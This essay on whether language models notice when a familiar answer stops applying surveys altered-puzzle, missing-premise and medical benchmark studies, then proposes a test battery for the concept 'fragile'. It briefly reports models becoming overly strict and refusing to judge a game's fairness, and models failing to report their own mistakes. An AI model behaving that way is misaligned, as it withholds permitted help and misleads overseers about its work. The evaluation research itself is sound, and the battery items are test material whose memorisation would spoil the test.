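Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because experts often disagree about how much a finding matters. *ER-Reason* (2025) describes similar questions based on the notes of real emergency-room patients. As each laboratory result, scan or examination arrived, doctors rated its effect on the possible diagnoses from −2 to +2. They gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time, though they agreed much better on which diagnoses were more likely. A model that matched one doctor's exact ratings half the time would do about as well as another doctor.

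## Do models notice when a familiar answer no longer fits?

When a doctor receives a laboratory result, or a model is told that the kitylu isn't made of titanium and then asked the same question again, it is clear that there is something new to consider. But the fact that makes the usual answer wrong is often there from the start, among many irrelevant ones, and nobody points it out.

Familiar problems with one altered detail test whether a thinker notices a fact that makes the usual answer wrong. They test whether the thinker understands a claim's limits more directly than problems that announce the fact, because an announcement already suggests that something has changed. Someone who has only learned the usual answer will repeat it, while someone who knows what the answer depends on can see that the condition is missing. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, though, because a person who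 knows that matches need oxygen may still miss the word "vacuum" in a long description.

### The chameleons

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) started from well-known puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple chameleons, 15 yellow ones and 17 maroon ones. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Could all the chameleons end up the same colour?

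The chameleons could never all become the same colour. Each meeting lowers the counts of two colours by 1 and raises the third by 2. Adding 2 changes the remainder after division by 3 in the same way as subtracting 1, so all three remainders shift together. They start as 1, 0 and 2, so no two can ever be equal. If all the chameleons were one colour, the counts for the other two would both be zero and have the same remainder, which is impossible.

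The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, and the answer becomes yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, leaving all 47 maroon. Anyone who understood the old argument can see that it depends on the three counts having different remainders when divided by 3, and that two counts of 15 have the same remainder. Someone who had never heard the argument would probably find the answer even faster.

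Malek and colleagues made 97 puzzles trivial with small edits like this. Models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the edited ones, often because they reused steps from the original solutions.

### Changed rules and irrelevant details

Earlier tests changed a convention and told the model about the change. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this in 11 tasks, including addition in base 9, where 15 + 26 is 42. GPT-4 and three other models did consistently worse than under the usual conventions, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The researchers also asked simpler questions, such as which number follows another in base 9, to check that a model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so it mostly understood the rule but still couldn't apply it reliably. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16,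 which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. This suggests that practice with a base mattered more than its closeness to base 10.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tested the opposite mistake, changing an answer that should stand. It gave models school mathematics problems with added clauses that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, and every model's score fell. Suppose Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses seven and she sells the rest for $2 each. She makes $18 even if five of the eggs are smaller than the others, but a model may subtract the five.

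Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, put the largest of these losses at 65%. They rebuilt the test and added a control, neutral clauses of the same length containing the same numbers, to separate distraction from the effect of a longer problem. In Llama-3.3-70B, they found that a distracting clause disrupts the stage at which the model chooses its operations, before it fills in the numbers. Some components of the model already counteracted the wrong choice but were too weak to prevent it, and strengthening them corrected about half of the failures.

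### Recitation, a slip or a harder problem?

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, most of them suitable for elementary school. In one, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version they drive away from each other and never meet. The researchers also tried an instruction that the problem was correct and that the model should take it literally:

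| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Altered, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% | 26% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 30% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 82% | 21% | 32% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 27% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% | 35% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models recite stored solutions. But the models might instead be treating the changes to the problems as mistakes by the person asking, which is often a sensible guess, or the altered problems might be harder.

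The instruction tests the idea that models give the familiar answer because they suspect a mistake in the altered problem. It raised scores on the altered problems by only about 5 percentage points on average, so suspected mistakes can't be the main explanation. A careful person who suspected a mistake would also mention it rather than answer a different question. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. The researchers found that models often became too strict, for instance refusing to say whether a game was fair because the problem hadn't defined fairness.

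Difficulty is a good explanation for some drops in other tests. Scores fell when *GSM-Symbolic* changed the numbers in its problems, but *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) points out that larger numbers make arithmetic harder whatever a model understands. Base-9 addition may also be harder than ordinary addition. But difficulty is a poor explanation for the chameleon results, because the altered puzzle is much easier than the original. To check that models could solve the easy version, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of their altered puzzles in a new setting. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team when they meet a rival. Every model did better on the rewritten puzzles, so the familiar wording was part of the problem.

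But the football version can't distinguish reciting the original answer from suspecting a mistake in the question, because a model that doesn't recognize the original puzzle would do neither. The instruction can separate these two explanations, but it doesn't rule out that the altered puzzles are too difficult. Together, the results make recitation the best explanation for most of these failures, though testing the same puzzles with both controls would give stronger evidence. Even when Yan and colleagues gave o1 the instruction and showed it the original problem with its solution, it solved only 49% of the altered problems.

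These results are from models that companies have since replaced several times. Both sets of puzzles are also public, so a newer model could learn that the cars never meet, just as older models learned that they do. A high score on the same puzzles today would therefore be weak evidence that models notice such changes.

### Questions without an answer

Sometimes the altered detail leaves a question with no answer at all. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one necessary fact from each of 582 school mathematics problems. By their definition, the full set of premises P gives exactly one valid answer to the question and the reduced set P′ doesn't:

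number of valid answers from P = 1, but number of valid answers from P′ ≠ 1

If James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, he runs 540 metres a week. If the problem doesn't say how long a sprint is, a model should point this out. GPT-4o did so 47% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 16%. R1's responses were also more than twice as long as its responses to complete problems. Reasoning models often noticed early on that something was missing, but then kept guessing what the user meant.

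The researchers take this as a sign that reasoning models lack critical thinking. Their figures are less clear, because o1, a reasoning model, pointed out the missing fact 56% of the time, slightly more often than any non-reasoning model. Most models also did well when the gap was obvious. When a story about cookies ended by asking about pencils, nearly all the non-reasoning models and several reasoning models objected more than 90% of the time.

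In Yan and colleagues' test, no model recognized more than 15% of the problems that had no solution. Telling the models to read literally and showing them one example of an unsolvable problem raised GPT-4.5's rate from 13% to 58%, but R1's only from 3% to 11%. GPT-4.5 seems to have assumed that a question must have an answer. This is a milder fault than being unable to recognize that a problem has no solution, because the model could drop the assumption when told to.

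Some newer models are much better at this, at least when they only have to find information. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Dental Chart Image Interpretation* includes questions about details that a dental chart doesn't contain. GPT-5 Pro made up an answer 2.2% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The clinicians who took the same test never did. Seeing that a chart has no entry for a tooth is easier than working out that a mathematics problem needs another number, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5 Pro would do well on Fan and colleagues' problems.

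### None of the other answers

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 81% to 43% for Llama-3.3-70B. The other three models, none of them reasoning models, lost 26 to 37 percentage points.

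The two versions set different tasks, which weakens the researchers' argument that a model that reasons should do equally well on both because the medicine is the same. A student can often pick the best of several options without being sure that it is right, but choosing "None of the other answers" requires rejecting every alternative. Models may also avoid that option because it is seldom correct in exams. Including it in questions where it is wrong would show how often a model chooses it in general, and giving the test to medical students would show how much harder the new version is. Without these controls, the drop in accuracy is only moderate evidence of recitation. The two reasoning models' smaller drops fit either explanation, because reasoning also helps with rejecting options.

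### People have habits too

People also persist with a method they have practised when it no longer suits the problem. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after experiments that Abraham Luchins published in 1942. Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars:

| Jars hold | Amount wanted | Practised method | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127 and 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 | None |
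| 23, 49 and 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20 | 23 − 3 = 20 |
| 28, 76 and 3 | 25 | 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, which is wrong | 28 − 3 = 25 |

After solving several problems like the one in the top row, most people used the long method for the middle row too, and many then couldn't solve the bottom one. People without the practice rarely had trouble with the bottom problem. So failing to notice that a familiar method has stopped working doesn't show that someone can't subtract, or doesn't understand what the jars are for.

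*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 medical questions written to provoke this effect. In one, a patient who was born without a brain takes blood thinners and has become less alert. These signs would normally make a doctor suspect bleeding in the brain and order a scan, but here the right choice is to ask for more information. In another question, o1 answered that a patient's blood pressure should be rechecked on the forehead, where it can't be measured. Five physicians averaged 66% on the test, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%.

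Newer models have closed this gap. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) gave them the same questions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did about as well as the physicians. GPT-5.1 also avoided the earlier mistake about the forehead. The questions are public, so some of the improvement may come from training on them. More than half also include seeking more information as an answer option, which could favour a model that had only become more cautious.

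Most of the physicians got the same 20 questions wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 55% of these and reliably wrong on 25%. Shidara and colleagues infer that models may be less prone to the effect than people. That comparison is unfair to the physicians, because the researchers picked questions the physicians had done badly on. But the results do show that models and physicians often fail on different questions.

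Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *MedEinst*. They wrote 5,383 pairs of cases in which the second case changed the findings that distinguish two diseases, making the other disease the right diagnosis. When GPT-5 had diagnosed the original case correctly, it repeated that diagnosis for the altered case 52% of the time and got the altered case right 29% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated its diagnosis 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43% of the time. GPT-5 ignored the decisive finding in over a third of its errors.

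These figures probably exaggerate the influence of habit. The researchers deliberately chose cases in which the two diseases were almost equally likely, and GPT-5 diagnosed only 54% of the original cases correctly. A model that can't tell the two diseases apart and always names the same one will get the altered case wrong whenever it gets the original right. That error comes from missing knowledge, not from a habit that stops the model from using what it knows. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96%, but checking a diagnosis that is already given is much easier than making one.

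Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the physicians on Kim and colleagues' questions but did badly on these, perhaps because the questions require different reasoning. A patient with no brain cannot have a brain bleed, so a model only has to notice that one fact and draw one conclusion. To distinguish two similar diseases, a model has to weigh several findings, and it can notice all of them and still give the usual disease too much weight.

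### A switch and a gate

Even much newer models can misapply what they have learned to something unfamiliar. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 mazes, 35 of which contained a switch and a gate. Astra solved 11 of the 15 mazes without them and Opus 5.5 solved seven, whereas no earlier model had solved more than four of the 50. Neither solved any of the other 35, which the study attributes to the models applying a familiar convention to an unfamiliar object.

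The switch and gate set Astra and Opus 5.5 back more than they did the earlier models. That doesn't necessarily mean the newer models are more rigid, because the earlier ones made so little progress in any maze that they had less progress to lose. But all the newer models' failed attempts ended in a stall, so getting stuck evidently wasn't enough to make them work out what the gate required.

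## What would a sound test of conceptual competence look like?

Physics teachers discovered decades ago that students can solve set problems without grasping the concepts in them. A student may put the right numbers into force = mass × acceleration and still believe that a thrown ball carries a supply of force that gradually runs out. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test that detects such beliefs without requiring any calculation.

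### The truck and the car

One question asks what forces a heavy truck and a small car exert on each other when they collide. Most of the wrong answers match a belief that the authors already knew students held:

| Answer | Belief it suggests |
|---|---|
| The truck exerts the greater force | Greater mass means greater force |
| Only the truck exerts a force | Greater mass means greater force |
| Neither exerts a force, and the car was just in the way | Obstacles exert no force |
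| The car exerts the greater force | None on the authors' list |
| Both exert the same force | Newton's third law, which is correct |

Most physics professors thought the questions were too trivial to be informative until they saw their own students' results. Regular high-school classes in Arizona averaged 27% before their physics course and 48% after it. Random guessing among the five options would average 20%. Students with only moderate scores could still do well on conventional exams.

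Hestenes and colleagues also interviewed students about their answers. Students who had the right concept rarely chose a wrong answer, but students who lacked it fairly often chose the right answer for a wrong reason. They therefore advise teachers to treat any score below about 80% as an upper limit on what a student understands.

### Wrong answers written for people

This design depends on knowing what mistakes people make, so it has the weakness that Mancoridis and colleagues saw in using keystones to test models. A model with a wrong idea of force that people don't share might choose the right answer because none of the wrong answers fits that idea.

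Models have done well on these inventories for some time. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) cites research in which ChatGPT-3.5 matched a typical first-semester student on the Force Concept Inventory and ChatGPT-4 approached expert level. Aldazharova, Issayeva and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI's problem solving in physics*, found that GPT-4 sometimes made a familiar mistake, relying on the old idea that a moving object carries a force within it. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, gave GPT-4o many inventories. In every subject except laboratory skills, it beat the average undergraduate who had taken the relevant course, but the researchers couldn't rule out that its training text had included some of the questions.

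*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 21 questions about relative motion that were not yet online. Each model answered every question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, which rose to about 85% with reasoning switched on. The 267 students who took the test averaged 62%.

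GPT-5.2 nevertheless got one fairly easy question wrong all 30 times. Alice passes on a boat as a drone flies straight across the river, and the question is whether the drone moves faster relative to her than relative to the bank. If the drone's speed is v and the boat's is u, then

drone's speed relative to Alice = √(v² + u²)

The drone's speed as seen from the boat is always greater than v. About 84% of the students got this right, but GPT-5.2 said that nobody could tell without knowing the speeds. It had misread the drawing and thought that the drone was flying partly along the river. In that case its answer would have been reasonable, because the drone could seem slower from a boat going the same way. If a student chose this answer, a teacher might suspect a poor grasp of relative velocity, but the model's answer revealed a problem with reading pictures.

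GPT-5.2 got 11 questions wrong at least once, and on seven of them its most common wrong answer differed from the students'. Tufino and colleagues also stress that each model's wrong answers were concentrated on one option, while the students' were spread out. That is weaker evidence of a difference, because asking one model 30 times is more like asking one student 30 times than asking 267 students once each.

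### What the test has to rule out

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity. Only 32% included a comparison with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

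One check is whether scores on different tests of the same ability correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this check, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described in 1955, to language models. The check needs some care because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will rank models similarly. For conceptual competence, comparing one model's performance across concepts would be more informative. A model that sorts fragile things well but soluble things badly should also be better at drawing conclusions about fragile things than about soluble ones.

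People should also take the test, under the same conditions as the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that human participants often get instructions and practice questions that models don't. Without human results, nobody can tell whether a model that fails a question lacks the concept or whether most competent people would fail it too.

The questions should be new, and some should involve invented concepts, because familiar knowledge can interfere with a model's answers. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes a world in which force equals mass times velocity, so a steady push produces a steady speed and things stop as soon as the push does. Many students believe the real world works this way, and the Force Concept Inventory lists that belief among its misconceptions. Three models read 12 plain descriptions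 of events in the invented world and had to work out its rules. In four of five attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro reverted to ordinary physics.

Wording and order also matter. In English, one question from Tufino and colleagues described a reference frame as "comoving", a word with a special meaning in relativity. GPT-5.2 answered correctly 3% of the time with that wording and 80% of the time when the researchers changed the word to "attached".

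Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026) show in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* how much earlier messages can affect a model's answer. They asked models how fast a basketball would be moving at the bottom of a ramp one metre high. The best of the three options is 3.4 m/s, which treats the ball as hollow and rolling. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 chose it only 2.5% of the time. The researchers then inserted two messages, an answer attributed to the model and a user's objection arguing for another option. GPT-5 then chose 3.4 m/s in 72% of conversations. In two-thirds of the conversations, one of the inserted messages had argued for 3.4 m/s, so the model may mostly have been recognizing a good answer that it rarely reached by itself. To test what a model can come up with by itself, an examiner should ask each question in a fresh conversation, and continue a conversation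 only to test how the model responds to new information.

The answer key needs checking too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. In three sets taken from public sources, 148 of the 152 apparent failures were due to a flawed question, a wrong key or faulty grading. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key gave √6P/18, which is equal. The physicists reviewed only apparent failures in these sets, so they would have missed any wrong key that matched the model's answer. Still, the result is a strong reason to read a model's argument before marking its answer wrong.

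### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

One of the best physics students Hestenes interviewed had missed several questions on the inventory because of poor English. Cognitive scientists would say that the student's performance (behaviour on a particular occasion) didn't reflect the student's competence (underlying knowledge). In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should make the same distinction when a machine fails at something people can do.

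Firestone's examples come from research on babies and chimpanzees. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported. They seem to expect it to fall, and may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well. Chimpanzees raised among people never learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which makes it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying ability to learn language.

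A fair comparison between people and machines sometimes requires placing the same restrictions on people. Image classifiers have labelled patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which seems less absurd given that they had to choose a label from a fixed list. When people had to choose from such a list, they chose the machines' labels more often than they would have by chance.

The distinction could become an excuse for any failure, since one can always imagine some obstacle. Nim's case suggests that examiners can prevent this by naming the obstacle, removing it and repeating the test. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that models miscount the r's in "strawberry" because they receive text in chunks instead of letters. One can check this by putting spaces between the letters. Tufino and colleagues ran a similar check by switching on GPT-5.2's reasoning. Its score on a question about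 a falling pendulum rose from 60% to 100%, but it still nearly always got the drone question wrong. The next step would be to describe the drone's path in words.

Examiners also have to decide how much help is fair. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a proposal by Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin that a model can do something if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". How useful this standard is depends on which conditions count as appropriate. Letting a model write out its reasoning removes an obstacle, but telling it that foam softens a fall supplies part of what the test was meant to measure. It would be best to decide what help to allow before seeing any results.

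### A battery for "fragile"

The following battery of tests meets most of these requirements for a single concept. Unless otherwise noted, each item is about a glass vase that someone might drop on a stone floor.

| Item | Answer to look for |
|---|---|
| **Sort:** an eggshell, a sandcastle, a steel vase painted to look like china, a rubber duck | The eggshell and the sandcastle are fragile |
| **Consequence:** one sealed box holds something fragile and another holds a saucepan. Which goes at the bottom? | The saucepan |
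| **Exclusion:** could a fragile thing last ten years on a shelf? Could someone safely hammer nails with it? | Yes to the shelf, no to the hammering |
| **Defeater:** the vase is tempered, and vases like it survive falls onto stone | Withdraw both "it is fragile" and "it will break if I drop it" |
| **Mask:** the vase is packed in thick foam | Keep "it is fragile", withdraw "it will break if I drop it" |
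| **Irrelevant fact:** the vase is blue | Keep both claims |
| **Restoration:** the report about tempering was about another vase, or someone removes the foam | Return to whatever the model had withdrawn |
| **Explanation:** why are glass vases fragile, and would they be if cracks in glass soon stopped spreading? | Cracks spread easily through glass, so probably not |

The sorting item tests correct application, which is relevant on every account of understanding. The items on consequences and exclusions test inferential role, as Sellars and Brandom describe it. If an inferentialist also wants concepts to connect with perception, the examiner can use photographs in the sorting item. The reasons for the next three items come from Pollock's work on defeaters and Brandom's work on ranges of inference. These three items belong together because a model that always withdraws claims would pass the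 first, and one that never withdraws them would pass the last.

Restoration tests the ability that Schaefer thought Brandom's older theory couldn't explain. The explanation item follows Hills. A model could recite its first half from a textbook, but the second half is a what-if question of the kind Barman and colleagues proposed for their benchmark.

The defeater item shows why an examiner should be open to disagreement. Suppose a model says that a tempered vase is still fragile because tempered glass shatters completely once a crack gets through its hardened surface. That is true, and it is a reasonable basis for calling the vase fragile. A model that really reasons this way should say much the same about a car's side window, which is also tempered, when asked in a separate conversation, and it should still expect the vase to survive an ordinary fall. A model that passes both checks deserves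 credit.

A test can compare a familiar concept, such as "fragile", with an invented one. Suppose a thing is "murrid" if it crumbles when it gets wet, and murrid bricks crumble because water dissolves the glue between their grains. A coat of wax is then a mask, a glue that water can't dissolve is a defeater, and the bricks' colour is irrelevant. A model that does well with "murrid" but badly with "fragile" probably can handle such concepts in general but lacks some knowledge about glass or foam. The opposite result would suggest that it has learned a lot about fragile things but can't apply the same reasoning elsewhere.

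Each item needs several versions, and the examiner should ask for both judgements and actions. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) notes that researchers often test models either on judging language or on producing it, and then draw conclusions about linguistic competence in general. To test whether a model understands "fragile", an examiner could ask it to judge someone else's packing plan and also to write its own.

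The examiner should read the explanations even when the answers are right. On a question about water in a container sliding down a rough slope, GPT-5.2 once chose the correct picture after arguing that the water's surface would be steeper than the slope, which is physically impossible. Asking the model to check its own work isn't enough, because in each of Zhang's invented or historical worlds, a model that had made a mistake reported none at least two-thirds of the time.

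### Counting the items together

Suppose that a model takes the battery for 100 concepts, and that the examiner groups the items into four types: sorting, inferring, revising and explaining. The model scores 90% on each type. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic shows how little the four scores reveal by themselves:

| How the mistakes are distributed | Concepts passed on all four types |
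|---|---|
| All on the same ten concepts | 90 |
| Independently of each other | About 66 (0.9⁴ = 0.656) |
| Never two on the same concept | 60 |

The model in the top row has a good grasp of 90 concepts and no grasp of ten, while the model in the bottom row has some weakness in 40 concepts. Someone who saw only their 90% averages couldn't tell them apart, but the difference matters to anyone who relies on these models.

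Zhang reports results from a world where force equals mass times velocity. Of 15 attempts by three models, 11 found the rules, 10 restated them in usable form, 14 predicted new events and 11 organized the rules well, but only six passed all four parts. Claude Opus 4.7 failed only at restating the rules and GPT-5.5 only at organizing them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly failed to find them. An examiner should therefore publish the separate scores along with the joint one.

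Joint scoring makes it more important that every part belongs in the test. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five attempts but failed three of them because its rules were repetitive or poorly connected. Without the requirement for good organization, nine of the 15 attempts would have passed instead of six. The test also failed any answer that used a forbidden word such as "inertia", even to say that this world had no inertia. The ban prevents models from reciting textbook physics, but it could also fail a model that understood the new rules.

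Joint scoring can also be too strict. With four questions of each type, a person who understands every concept but makes a careless mistake on 2% of questions would answer all 16 correctly for only 72% of concepts. Allowing one mistake per type would raise that to 99%, while someone who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would still pass less than 1% of the time. It would also allow a thinker like Peter to pass, who rejects one obvious truth for a reason but otherwise uses the concept normally. Results from people would show whether one mistake per type is the right allowance.

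### Would training on the battery help?

If the battery became popular, developers would probably train models on it. In 1992, Hestenes and colleagues warned teachers that students can memorize the inventory's answers, which matter only because of the reasoning that normally leads to them. They suggested that a teacher may be able to spot leaked answers when a whole class picks the same wrong option. This wouldn't work for models, since GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option on the drone question every time without having seen the question before.

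A model can also learn cues that tend to accompany the right answers, instead of learning the concept. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that seemed to recognize skin cancer in photographs but was partly relying on rulers, which appeared less often in pictures of harmless growths. A model trained on the "fragile" battery might learn that foam means "keep the claim" and that colours never matter. The examiner could expose this by changing the role of each cue. A fragile vase is still fragile when packed in foam, but a vase made of foam isn't. If a shop paints only its steel vases blue, learning that one of its vases is blue is a good reason to stop calling it fragile.

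Training can improve more than the score, however, and the right thing to look for is improvement on a different kind of test. Wells taught physics with experiments and discussion instead of lectures, and avoided teaching to the inventory. His regular class rose from 28% to 64% on it, compared with 27% to 48% for the regular Arizona classes, and also did better on a separate test of problem-solving. This isn't conclusive, because Wells helped write the inventory and the class had only 18 students.

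The examiner could keep some concepts and one whole type of item out of a model's training. If practice in sorting, inferring and explaining also made the model better at restoring claims about concepts it hadn't practised, it would be hard to argue that it had learned only the test. Such a result is far from guaranteed, since practice on ArgGYM's symbolic arguments hardly carried over to everyday language. If a model did achieve it, having been trained for the purpose would not count against the model, because people also learn most of their concepts through teaching and practice.
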